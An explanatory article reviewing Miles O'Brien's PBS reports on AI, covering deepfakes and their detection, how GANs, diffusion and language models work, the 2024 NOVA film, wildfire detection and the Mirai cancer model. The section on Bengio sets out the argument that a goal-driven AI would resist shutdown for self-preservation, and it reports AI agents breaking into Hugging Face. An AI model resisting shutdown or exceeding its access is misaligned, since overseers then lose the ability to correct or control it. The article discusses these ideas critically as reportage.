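# Miles O'Brien's PBS NewsHour reports on artificial intelligence

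## O'Brien's AI reports for the NewsHour and the 2019 report on deepfakes

Miles O'Brien is an American television journalist who has been the science correspondent of the PBS NewsHour, the nightly news programme of US public television, since 2010 (PBS now spells it News Hour). He previously spent nearly seventeen years at CNN as a correspondent and anchor covering science, technology, the environment and aerospace. In 2003 he led CNN's sixteen hours of live coverage of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to PBS News' *Miles O'Brien* page. He runs his own production company, MOBIAS Media, and makes documentaries for the PBS science series NOVA and investigative series FRONTLINE. He is also a pilot, and the NewsHour often calls him its aviation correspondent.

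Artificial intelligence is a small part of O'Brien's work for the NewsHour. His PBS News author page lists 58 entries from January 2023 to early June 2025, and one of them is about AI. About twenty cover space and astronomy and fourteen cover aviation; most of the rest cover climate, energy, water and wildlife. None of his 23 entries from 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, is about AI, though they include reports on right whales, gas stoves and the ruined reactors at Fukushima. His ten latest entries, from July 31 to November 18, 2026, also include nothing on AI.

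The count is approximate. It leaves out June 2025 to July 2026, when his report on antibiotics most likely aired, and the PBS archive is incomplete. For example, the archive lacks his 2011 report on the computer Watson and his June 2024 report *Boeing's Starliner lifts off after delays and cost overruns*. The list below, which takes most of its dates and lengths from PBS News' *artificial intelligence* page, may therefore be missing a report or two.

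| Date | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2011 | not given | IBM's Watson, a computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| December 5, 2018 | 7:51 | Robots that work beside people, at a laboratory at MIT |
| June 12, 2019 | 9:37 | Deepfakes |
| March 27, 2024 | 8:23 | Wildfire detection |
| May 27, 2026 | 7:31 | New antibiotics |

PBS does not list a year for these entries. The antibiotics report is probably from 2026, because PBS News has no O'Brien story for that day in 2025. The robot report was part of a NewsHour series on the future of work and is only partly about AI. The wildfire report aired on the day NOVA premiered O'Brien's film "A.I. Revolution".

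### Machine learning and neural networks

O'Brien's Watson report was his first to explain how computers learn. It aired on the evening the machine began its televised match against two human champions. PBS NewsHour's *Miles vs. Watson* (2011) recounts that he had played Watson the week before with David Gondek, one of its makers, and lost, repeatedly making excuses about sleep and breakfast.

Watson ran on 90 servers and had no internet connection during play. Its makers had loaded it with encyclopedias, the Bible and much of the archive of The New York Times, but stored text alone could not answer a clue built on a pun, so they also used machine learning. O'Brien explains the technique with the letter A in *A: This Computer Could Defeat You at 'Jeopardy!' Q: What Is Watson?* Instead of trying to define the letter, programmers give the machine millions of examples, and it finds a pattern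 that lets it recognise an A it has not seen before. Watson learned in the same way from thousands of old *Jeopardy!* questions with their correct answers.

David Ferrucci, who led the project at IBM, told O'Brien that he often could not say why Watson got a question right or wrong. This is generally true of programs that learn from examples, because nobody has written down the rule they follow. O'Brien treated it as a joke, asking what could go wrong and cutting to HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. The report's only other discussion of danger followed, when the futurist Ray Kurzweil granted that AI can be destructive and mentioned cruise missiles before moving on to disease and poverty.

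Watson combined many separate algorithms. Most of the systems in O'Brien's later reports rest instead on neural networks, programs of connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Each unit takes in numbers x, multiplies each by a weight w (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a result:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here b is another adjustable number and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. A large network has millions or billions of weights, which start out random. To train it, a program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and works out which small change to each weight would shrink the error. The program then makes all those changes at once and goes on to the next example. After enough rounds, the network usually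 handles new examples, provided they resemble the ones it has seen.

### The report of June 12, 2019

In the spring of 2018, O'Brien made "Junk News", a series about Facebook, whose news feed learns what each user likes and shows them more of it. According to PBS News's summary, one instalment showed how people exploit that design to spread misinformation. His 2019 report returned to false information, this time in the form of deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or voice recordings made with machine learning. The anchor, Judy Woodruff, opened by saying that the House Intelligence Committee would hold a hearing on the subject the next day.

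*Why 'deepfake' videos are becoming more difficult to detect* (O'Brien, 2019) opened with a playful demonstration. Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California and co-founder of Pinscreen, a company whose app makes 3-D avatars, put a model of O'Brien's face on his own head in live video, so that the face followed Li's movements. O'Brien then tried on other people's faces, including those of the Japanese and Canadian prime ministers and Justin Bieber. Li said he had meant the technique for entertainment, but conceded that people could use it for something really bad. He said researchers in his field all assumed that eventually nobody would be able to tell real from fake. Visual effects studios could already get close with enough effort, and he thought fakes that anyone could make were not far behind.

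Li's technique is a kind of puppetry in which one person's movements drive another person's face. O'Brien showed two other techniques. A face swap changes only the face and keeps the body and its movements, as in a clip that put Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence. In a lip-sync deepfake, most of the footage is genuine, and the software redraws the mouth to fit a new soundtrack. The comedian Jordan Peele had used this method to make Barack Obama appear to give a speech, imitating Obama's voice himself. In the week of the broadcast, somebody had made a lip-sync deepfake of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

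The darker half of the report features Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, who specialises in detecting altered images. His nightmare was a fake video of President Trump announcing a nuclear launch against North Korea, posted from Trump's own hacked Twitter account and leading to war within seconds. He asked himself whether this was likely and answered no, but "it's not a zero probability". That fairly describes a small chance of a very large harm, though viewers probably remembered the scenario longer than the caveat. O'Brien also gave a real example from a month earlier, when a doctored video that made Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seem drunk spread widely, even though it was made without deepfake technology.

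### How a GAN works

O'Brien credited much of the progress in fakes to the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method that dates from 2014. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The first, the generator G, starts from a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image, G(z). The second, the discriminator D, receives an image and puts out a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. In each round of training:

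1. The generator makes a batch of fakes.
2. The discriminator grades a mixture of these fakes and real photographs.
3. The training program adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it grades the mixture more accurately.
4. It then adjusts the generator's weights so that the next fakes get higher grades.

Both networks pull on the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

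The first term is large when the discriminator assigns real images x a high probability of being real, and the second is large when it assigns fakes a low probability. The generator can affect only the second term, and it lowers the total by making fakes that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. In the ideal case, the process ends when the fakes match the real images so closely that the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of one half.

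Farid described this to O'Brien as a conversation in which one program offers a picture, the other objects that it looks fake, and the first tries again, a few billion times over. That is a good summary for television, but it leaves out how the generator's changes are chosen. The discriminator is a neural network, so the training program can trace the grade back through the network and compute which changes to the picture would have raised it. A bare "no" would provide very little information about how to improve the picture. Farid concluded that because the skill is now in the software, people without that skill can make convincing fakes.

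GANs are no longer the main method. Even in 2019, the face-swapping programs popular with hobbyists relied largely on autoencoders, in which one network compresses any face into a short code for pose and expression, and a second, trained on a single person, rebuilds that person's face from the code. Giving the second network the code from someone else's face produces the swap. Since about 2022, most image and video generators have used diffusion models. In training, random noise is added to real pictures and the network learns to estimate it. The network can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion training is more stable than training two networks against each other, and it works better for varied scenes. Some fast generators still use adversarial training as part of their method.

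### Detecting the fakes

To defend against election fakes, Farid's team was studying how each candidate speaks and how their gestures accompany their speech, using what he described as hundreds of hours of video. The team aimed to have a model for every major-party candidate. Someone would upload a suspect clip, and the system would compare it with the candidate's earlier interviews and estimate how likely it was to match them.

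The useful signal is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measurements rise and fall together. If a politician nearly always lifts the chin on a stressed word, chin and voice will correlate strongly in genuine footage. A lip-sync deepfake breaks this link because the head still moves with the old speech while the mouth follows the new one. In puppetry or a face swap, the mannerisms are the performer's. These differences can expose a deepfake even when the image is flawless.

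This kind of model has limits that O'Brien did not discuss. It protects only people with many hours of public footage, which excludes nearly everybody. A candidate who is ill or joking with friends may move differently than in an interview. O'Brien also gave no error rate, which matters a great deal at the scale of a social network. If one clip in a thousand is fake and a detector wrongly flags one genuine clip in a hundred, then out of every thousand clips it will flag about ten genuine ones and at most one fake.

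Matt Turek, who ran the media forensics project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed O'Brien some of the 70 techniques the agency was supporting. One program compared lip movements with the sounds on the audio track and marked mismatches in red. Another estimated the three-dimensional shape of each face in a picture and the angle of the light falling on it, which revealed that a picture of two people sitting together was a composite. A third predicted how objects should move and flagged a security-camera video because the footage jumped where someone had edited out a car.

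Turek called the contest a game of cat and mouse, in which each additional check makes more work for the forger. The way GANs learn suggests that a forger with a copy of a detector could use it as the discriminator and train a generator to fool it. This is a reason to use many different checks rather than one very good one, and to keep some of them private.

O'Brien concluded that none of this would work unless YouTube and Facebook ran the software and deleted what it caught. Facebook had refused to delete the Pelosi video. Farid accused the platforms of being cavalier about harmful content because it draws viewers and so earns money. Nobody from either company appears in the report to answer him. This is a weakness, and a slightly odd one, since O'Brien had made an instalment of "Junk News" about Facebook's efforts to separate news from junk.

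### What came of the fears

Farid worried most about the 2020 election, but nobody has shown that a deepfake changed votes that year. Forgers had little reason to train a neural network when they could get a million views by slowing down a recording. Most of the misleading political clips that circulated were made with ordinary editing, like the Pelosi video, rather than with the kind of technology developed in Li's laboratory.

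Convincing impersonations of American politicians came later. In January 2024, AI-generated robocalls imitated President Biden in an apparent attempt to keep people from voting in New Hampshire, the Associated Press reported on PBS News. In July 2025, the State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to foreign and American officials, according to another Associated Press story on PBS News. O'Brien's report had been almost entirely about video, and the checks he showed, on lips, lighting and motion, can't be used on a telephone call.

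Turek had a broader fear, that people would "lose all trust in images and video", which can't be judged by any single election. The report spent much less time on fake pornography, which was already doing harm in June 2019. O'Brien gave one sentence to the use of celebrities' faces in pornography, and Farid included non-consensual pornography in a list of things the platforms tolerated. The problem has since spread far beyond celebrities. A later NewsHour report by O'Brien's colleagues William Brangham and Sam Lane, listed by PBS News, covered a sharp rise in AI tools that produce fake nude images of people, often without their knowledge.

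## Chatbots, deepfakes and risk in the 2024 NOVA film

O'Brien gave his fullest account of AI outside the NewsHour, in "A.I. Revolution", a 53-minute film for NOVA that premiered on March 27, 2024. His company MOBIAS Media made it for GBH, the Boston broadcaster that produces NOVA. O'Brien and Will Toubman produced the film, and O'Brien also reported and directed it, according to GBH (2024). The listed funders include a cruise line and an industrial manufacturer, but no AI company.

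Julia Cort, a NOVA executive producer, said in GBH's announcement that the media had covered people's fears at length, while many scientists were excited and optimistic. O'Brien was more critical at a press event that February, where he complained that other journalists find a credible technologist who sincerely believes in an "existential threat" and then never question the claim (Salon, 2024).

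The film's proportions reflect this view. It opens with a chatbot and a history of AI from Alan Turing to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It then spends about 21 minutes on useful applications, including cancer prediction, drug design, wildfire cameras and O'Brien's own artificial arm. It covers the dangers in about 12 minutes, from 37:20 to 49:23 according to the chapter times in BriefRead's online summary, *A.I. Revolution*, and then returns to the arm.

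### Pi and next-word prediction

In the opening scene, O'Brien prepares for an interview by asking a chatbot called Pi about Mustafa Suleyman instead of typing search terms. Pi's synthetic voice describes Suleyman as "a true pioneer". Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the laboratory behind AlphaGo, and later Inflection, the start-up that made Pi. O'Brien then meets him in London, and they talk about how conversation differs from search.

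The scene shows viewers how fluent chatbots had become, but it is a poor example of research. O'Brien asked a company's product about the company's founder and got praise, and the film doesn't show him checking the answer. His only caution is that chatbots "aren't perfect". He never mentions their best-known fault at the time, which was stating invented facts as confidently as true ones.

In PBS's *A.I. Revolution*, O'Brien says that a large language model takes in huge amounts of text, finds patterns in billions of words and guesses the next word in a sentence. He asks for a haiku about the blue sky and gets one that seems completely original. PBS also released his explanation of the technology as a clip of 1 minute 44 seconds.

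Each guess is really a list of probabilities. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these separate guesses:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

In training, the program compares each guess with the token that actually came next and computes the error as −log P, where P is the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 0.1 if P was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program then adjusts the weights to shrink the error, as with any neural network. To write a reply, it picks a token at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be picked, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the picks are random, the same question can produce different answers.

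This describes a machine that continues text. Given a question, it may add more questions instead of answering. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI added a second stage, in which people ranked the model's answers and further training made the higher-ranked kinds more likely. This technique, reinforcement learning, is the one O'Brien had explained minutes earlier, when he described how DeepMind's programs learned Atari games and Go through rewards, but he didn't connect it to chatbots. The omission matters for the later discussion of risk because several of the behaviours that worry researchers probably come from this second stage.

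PBS's separate clip, *How Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Work*, also contains an error that the full film mostly avoids. O'Brien seems to date ChatGPT to 2018, the year OpenAI released its first GPT model. ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Kellis's claim about understanding

Manolis Kellis, a professor of computer science at MIT, argues in the film that anyone who is good at predicting the next word must understand something about the sentence, such as its style and feeling. He says readers can't tell whether a human or a machine wrote the result, and calls this basically the definition of the Turing test. In its caption for the clip, PBS goes further than Kellis and says the AI "has to understand the sentence".

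A made-up example shows the appeal of his argument. Suppose a story reads: "She put the keys in the fridge and the milk in the drawer. To get the keys, she opened the ...". A program that used only information about which words tend to appear together would probably favour "drawer". To predict "fridge" reliably in stories like this one, a program has to track where things are.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, doesn't accept that a system understands language because it can predict words. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning links words to something outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to take one person's place in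 small talk. Then the other person, attacked by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, and it can't give useful advice.

Neither Bender nor any other critic of Kellis's claim appears in the film. This is a gap, though it would be unfair to call Kellis wrong.

 

The best evidence concerns the modest version of his claim. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Even so, they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal there. Learning to predict moves had led the network to build a model of what the text described, at least in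 one small, closed domain. Bender could still reply that this isn't meaning in her sense. But she also argued that her octopus would fail at practical requests, and today's chatbots easily handle requests like the one about the bear.

### Farid's demonstration

Hany Farid, the specialist in altered images who appeared in the 2019 report, had moved from Dartmouth to the University of California, Berkeley. For the film he recorded a Zoom call with O'Brien and uploaded ninety seconds of the audio to a voice-cloning program. He ticked a box stating that O'Brien had given permission, and joked that O'Brien hadn't. About twenty seconds later he could type any sentence and hear it in O'Brien's voice. He then made a video to match. O'Brien thought the eyes and mouth needed work but that the voice sounded like his.

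Farid also put O'Brien's face on the Terminator's body, and his team showed a newscaster who didn't exist. She was generated from a written description and didn't blink. O'Brien used an online tool to make videos in which he appeared to speak Mandarin, German and Greek.

The biggest change since 2019 was that forgers needed much less skill and material. Jordan Peele had imitated Barack Obama's voice himself, and Hao Li's live face puppetry came out of a specialist's laboratory. By 2024 a forger needed only a minute and a half of somebody's speech, and the only safeguard in Farid's demonstration was a box that anyone could tick. In a later PBS clip, a speaker explains that strange blinks and extra fingers are no longer reliable signs of a fake.

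The film covers GANs again and then diffusion, the newer method. O'Brien says that once the system knows how to turn an image into nothing, it can reverse the process. That is slightly wrong, because adding noise takes no learning. For a picture x₀, the training program simply computes

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise and the number a_t falls from nearly 1 (a clean picture) to nearly 0 (pure noise). All the learning is in estimating the noise, for which the network also gets the noise level t and a caption c. Training makes this error as small as possible:

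$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

The caption helps the network predict the image beneath the noise, so the network learns to rely on captions. A typed description can therefore guide the network later when it makes a new picture.

As a real case, O'Brien described a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, shared in May 2023 by an apparently verified Twitter account posing as Bloomberg News. The film puts the resulting fall in the stock market at half a trillion dollars, a figure that also appears in PBS's *How Deepfakes Manipulate Reality*. That figure looks too high. The S&P 500 index dipped by about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes. Its companies were worth roughly $35 trillion, so the loss was closer to $100 billion.

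O'Brien's 2019 report had shown several programs that caught fakes, but the film shows none. Farid instead says that fake video adds to people's existing distrust of governments, the media and academics. Viewers learn how easily someone could copy their voice but get no advice on what to do about it.

### Bengio and loss of control

Deepfakes fill about nine of the film's twelve minutes on danger, judging by their share of the transcript. The remaining three minutes or so cover extinction, nearer-term harms and regulation. GBH had advertised the film by asking whether people could use AI without creating "an uncontrollable force that ultimately destroys us".

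Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute, helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. He tells O'Brien that he became more concerned about the dangers the more he read and thought about them. O'Brien reads out the one-sentence statement that Bengio and many other experts signed in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. O'Brien then asks whether people couldn't just pull the plug, and is told that this would be the safest thing to do, before the system becomes powerful enough to stop them.

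The film then cuts to HAL refusing to open the pod bay doors. O'Brien had used the same computer as a joke in his Watson report thirteen years earlier. He says it may be some time before computers can act like movie supervillains, then turns to dangers he considers closer: bias and hate content, lost jobs, and help for terrorists who want to make bioweapons.

The film never explains why a machine would resist being switched off, so viewers have only the example of HAL. The usual argument doesn't assume malice. If a system chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, being switched off will generally hinder that goal, whatever it is, because a system that is off can't pursue anything. Bengio makes this argument in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describing staying in operation as a stepping stone toward almost any other goal. He adds that training on human writing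 may strengthen the tendency, because self-preservation is so common in what people write.

O'Brien criticized other journalists for not asking follow-up questions. He asked a good question about the plug, but the film includes no follow-up about how such a system might arise or how likely Bengio thinks it is. In *A New 'NOVA' Documentary Explores the Promises and Perils of A.I.*, O'Brien told Hautzinger that people have to listen to Bengio but shouldn't think "this is going to happen tomorrow". He also dismissed some of the recent alarm as "Chicken Little stuff", and said that we're cooked whether or not we develop AI.

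### Regulation and the speakers' interests

Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, says that nobody really understands how these systems reach their decisions, so developers must test them more thoughtfully before release. O'Brien then reports that the United States and Europe have begun work on a strategy for safe AI. He doesn't describe any of the rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act two weeks before the broadcast. (President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.)

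The main obstacle, according to O'Brien, is a race to dominate a technology with a predicted economic impact of $13 trillion by 2030. An interviewee whom PBS's transcript doesn't identify says the commercial incentive is so strong that "it's hard to stop that train", but that governments should be doing so. Suleyman, who speaks last, accepts that guardrails would delay progress. He still wants the conversation about them to begin now, because nobody can be sure how large the dangers are and they could be huge.

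The film also recommends only a conversation. Nobody in it proposes licences, outside inspections or legal liability, and nobody argues against regulation. The film would have been better if it had included the doubts of two of its interviewees, Alexander Amini of MIT and Petrina Kamya of the drug company Insilico Medicine, who told Salon they worried that regulation based on fear would slow life-saving research.

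Most of the people who speak about risk had some commercial interest in AI, which the film mentions only for Suleyman.

| Speaker | Employer | Subject | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hany Farid | University of California, Berkeley | Deepfakes and trust | Chief science officer of GetReal Labs |
| Justin Norman and Sarah Barrington | Graduate students of Farid's at Berkeley | Deepfakes and trust | None stated |
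| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal and Mila | Loss of control | Co-founded Element AI, which ServiceNow agreed to buy in 2020 |
| Daniela Rus | MIT | Opaque systems and testing | Co-founded Liquid AI |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection when filmed | Guardrails | Ran Inflection, then joined Microsoft |

PBS's description of a later NOVA interview, *The Deepfake Detective with Hany Farid*, includes Farid's position at GetReal Labs, where he works to authenticate digital media. Rus's business interest is closer to the content of the film, because she and Amini co-founded Liquid AI in 2023 to sell the kind of compact network that steers a self-driving car in it. O'Brien rides in the car and admires its 19 artificial neurons but doesn't mention the company.

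### The arm and the ending

O'Brien lost his left arm above the elbow after an accident in 2014. In the film he tries to replace his cable-driven arm with an electric one, controlled by software from the Chicago company Coapt. Electrodes pick up faint signals from the muscles in his stump. He trains the software by imagining a movement, such as closing his missing hand, while it records the pattern. Afterwards it chooses the movement m that is most probable given the signals s:

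$$P(m \mid s) \propto P(s \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the signals fit earlier examples of that movement, and the second measures how common the movement is. If an electrode shifts on the skin, the signals no longer fit the examples and the software identifies the wrong movement.

In the film's last minutes, O'Brien tries to set up his studio with a hook attached to the new arm, but the hook keeps opening on its own and dropping things. The app reports poor contact with his skin. He concedes that he hasn't given the arm enough time, and decides that the bottleneck is communicating his intentions to it, rather than the AI. He told Hautzinger that in practical usefulness, "rubber bands and a bicycle cable are about equal".

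O'Brien then concludes that machine learning can't give him Luke Skywalker's arm and can't create the Terminator either. He traces much of the hope and fear about AI to science fiction, though he grants that nobody knows where the technology is leading. He ends by saying that a revolution is starting. The ending is likeable, but the argument is weak, because a small classifier with badly placed electrodes shows almost nothing about what large language models can do, and Bengio's warning was about future systems.

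### Suleyman and Inflection since the film

O'Brien introduces the AI revolution with Mustafa Suleyman and his start-up, Inflection, but Suleyman and most of the company's staff had left by the night of the premiere. Microsoft's chief executive had announced Suleyman's appointment eight days earlier, on March 19, 2024, in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024). *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024) reported that Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's staff. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion just nine months before, according to McKay's *Inflection AI Pivots as CEO Mustafa Suleyman Joins Microsoft*. It carried on with a new chief executive and a revised business model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft appoints Inflection AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (2024).

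Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI and talks about risk more urgently than he did in the film. In December 2026 he predicted that models would exceed human performance on many, if not most, digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called safety, alignment and containment "the only thing that matters". He also said that Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the most advanced models, though he gave cost as the reason.

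He is particularly worried about treating AI as a being with feelings. In the film, he told O'Brien that the machine can "kind of come alive" in conversation. In a September 2026 essay, he criticised Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for treating AI like an ethical human and warned that this could lead to technology nobody can control, according to Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026).

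### Bengio's position by 2026

Bengio, who had signed warnings about AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 with $30 million to develop an alternative he calls "non-agentic" AI, Fortune reports. Such a system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could check other AI systems' actions before they carry them out. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this research had raised his optimism "by a big margin". In April, 80,000 Hours summarised critics' objections: the proposal may be less sound in practice than on paper, and may arrive too late to matter.

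The danger that O'Brien had thought some way off came closer in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that can take actions on their own, broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face. That September, Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, in an interview carried by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The next day, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million. Bengio is both optimistic and alarmed because he thinks a safer design is possible but that the leading companies are racing ahead with a dangerous one.

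Bengio has also become far more specific about regulation than anyone was in the film. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, saying the race results from their own choices: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

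## Reports on AI in science and medicine, 2024 to 2026

### The wildfire report

A few hours before NOVA showed the film, the NewsHour broadcast O'Brien's report on AI and climate change, *Scientists harness power of AI to battle wildfires* (O'Brien, 2024). He visited MyRadar, a small weather company in Orlando, Florida, that wanted to spot fires from space, and a laboratory in Berkeley, California, where robots test battery materials. William Brangham introduced the report by listing worries about jobs, what is real, and whether people can control a technology with "a very smart mind of its own". Then he said, "But it's not all as grim as it seems." PBS's written summary also lists online bias and omits the word "all" from Brangham's sentence.

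That small word changes the meaning. Brangham's version means that there is also some good news, which the report supports. The written version means that the dangers are smaller than people think, and nothing in the eight-minute report shows that. O'Brien doesn't return to deepfakes or bias. He returns to the fear of losing control only in his closing lines, where he plays a clip of the Terminator, "an existential threat", and then says AI may prove indispensable against humanity's most threatening problems. Spotting fires sooner wouldn't reduce any of the dangers on Brangham's list. The only scene relevant to jobs is in Berkeley, where what O'Brien calls "robotic lab technicians" work around the clock.

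MyRadar's founder, Andy Green, and its chief scientist, Sarvesh Garimella, explained the company's plan for 150 to 200 satellites, each a ten-centimetre cube. One would pass over any given place at least once an hour. Government satellites either pass over too rarely or produce images too coarse to show a small fire. Each MyRadar satellite would carry a thermal imager, an ordinary camera and a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of colour. Sending all the images to the ground would take too long, so a program on board would examine them and send down only an alert. The US weather agency, NOAA, was providing $800,000.

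The report contains no results, because MyRadar didn't expect to launch its first satellite until October 2024. O'Brien doesn't say how small a fire the system should be able to detect or how many false alarms the company would accept.

He does explain the software, a convolutional neural network, which is a type designed for images. He describes it as a set of virtual magnifying glasses, each looking for one kind of puzzle piece, such as an edge or a texture. Each magnifying glass is really a small grid of weights called a filter. The program lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight k by the pixel x beneath it, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and does it again:

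$$s_{i,j} = \sum_{u}\sum_{v} k_{u,v}\; x_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

The sums s form a map of where the pattern occurs. For example, a filter with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right gives large sums wherever a dark area meets a bright one to its right. The network applies the same filter across the whole image, so it can recognise smoke anywhere in the frame. It then shrinks the maps, applies new filters that respond to larger shapes, and outputs a probability that there is a fire. The operator has to choose how high this probability must be to trigger an alert. A low threshold catches smaller fires but also causes more false alarms from clouds and dust.

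O'Brien makes one slip when he says that labelled images "are sent back" to correct the network. The training program actually sends back the error in the network's guess.

The explanation also appears almost word for word in PBS's *A.I. Revolution*, where it introduces a program that reads mammograms. Both productions use the Terminator clip, but they otherwise overlap little, and none of the report's interviewees speaks in the film. The film's wildfire segment covers ALERTCalifornia, a working system that searches for smoke in video from more than 1,000 mountaintop cameras. CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, developed the detection software with scientists at the University of California, San Diego. Philip SeLegue of CAL FIRE shows O'Brien an alert as it comes in, for what looks like a faint wisp of smoke.

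This is better evidence than a plan for satellites, but O'Brien gives figures only for burned land. Fires burned nearly 700 acres of one command centre's territory in 2023, compared with 400,000 acres in 2020. Weather probably explains most of the difference, because the 2023 fires followed a very wet winter and the area burned across California was also more than 90 percent lower than in 2020. O'Brien rightly says only that the firefighters may, for all they know, have stopped some megafires early.

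Gerbrand Ceder showed O'Brien the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its software searches millions of scientific papers for patterns and predicts the properties of compounds that nobody has made, and its robots then try to make them. Ceder said work that used to take months now takes days. O'Brien didn't mention that other chemists were disputing the lab's best-known result. In November 2023 its scientists had reported in *Nature* that the robots made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and others re-examined the data and, earlier in the month of the broadcast, published a paper concluding that none of the compounds was new. They thought the software had misread X-ray measurements and mistaken known materials for new ones.

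### Mirai and the meaning of "accurate"

Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, was using machine learning to decipher dead languages when she learned in 2014 that she had breast cancer. She tells O'Brien in the NOVA film that she then wanted to help the people she had seen suffering during treatment. She developed a program called Mirai with Constance Lehman, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and others. Mirai uses a mammogram to estimate how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer within five years.

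Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021) describe how Mirai works in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*. Mirai starts from a base risk and adds an amount for each further year. The amount can't be negative, so a woman's five-year risk can't be lower than her four-year risk. They also trained Mirai against a second network that predicted which type of machine had taken the mammogram. This method, based on the idea behind GANs, makes Mirai less likely to rely on quirks of the equipment.

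O'Brien says Mirai is "between 75% and 84% accurate" in predicting cancer. The numbers come from *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (2022), which tested it on 128,793 mammograms from seven hospitals in five countries (O'Brien says four). But the paper reports concordance indices of 0.75 to 0.84, and a concordance index isn't a percentage of correct answers. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk r to the one who falls ill first:

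$$C = P(r_i > r_j \mid T_i < T_j)$$

Here T is the time until a patient's diagnosis. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Mirai scores 0.75, which means it ranks three out of four pairs of patients correctly.

O'Brien's own figures show why Mirai's supposed 84 percent isn't accuracy in the ordinary sense. He says that more than 3,800 of the 128,000 mammograms, or about 3 percent, led to a cancer diagnosis within five years. A program that always answered "no cancer" would therefore be right about 97 percent of the time, which is higher than Mirai's figure. But it would be useless, with a concordance index of 0.5, because it gives everyone the same risk.

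Viewers would have learned more from the number of cancers Mirai catches. Among patients at Emory, one of the seven hospitals, who later developed cancer, it rated 33.9 percent of Black patients and 40 percent of White patients as high-risk, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*. It correctly left about 91 percent of the other patients unflagged. About 23 of every 1,000 exams there preceded a cancer. Mirai would flag only eight or nine of those 23, along with roughly 85 other exams, so about nine in ten of its warnings would not be followed by cancer within five years.

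The fair comparison is with the methods doctors already have. At Massachusetts General, the traditional Tyrer-Cuzick model, which relies on facts such as age and family history, scored only 0.62 on a similar scale. O'Brien was right that Mirai is an advance, but the word he chose made it sound like a diagnosis.

Mirai has done worse in some later tests. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, its concordance index was 0.63. It also performed worse on cancers that appear between screenings, after a mammogram that looked clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers* reports scores of 0.67 to 0.72 in a test on 134,217 women. This suggests that some of Mirai's success in the original tests came from tumours that were already faintly visible.

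### Mirai in use

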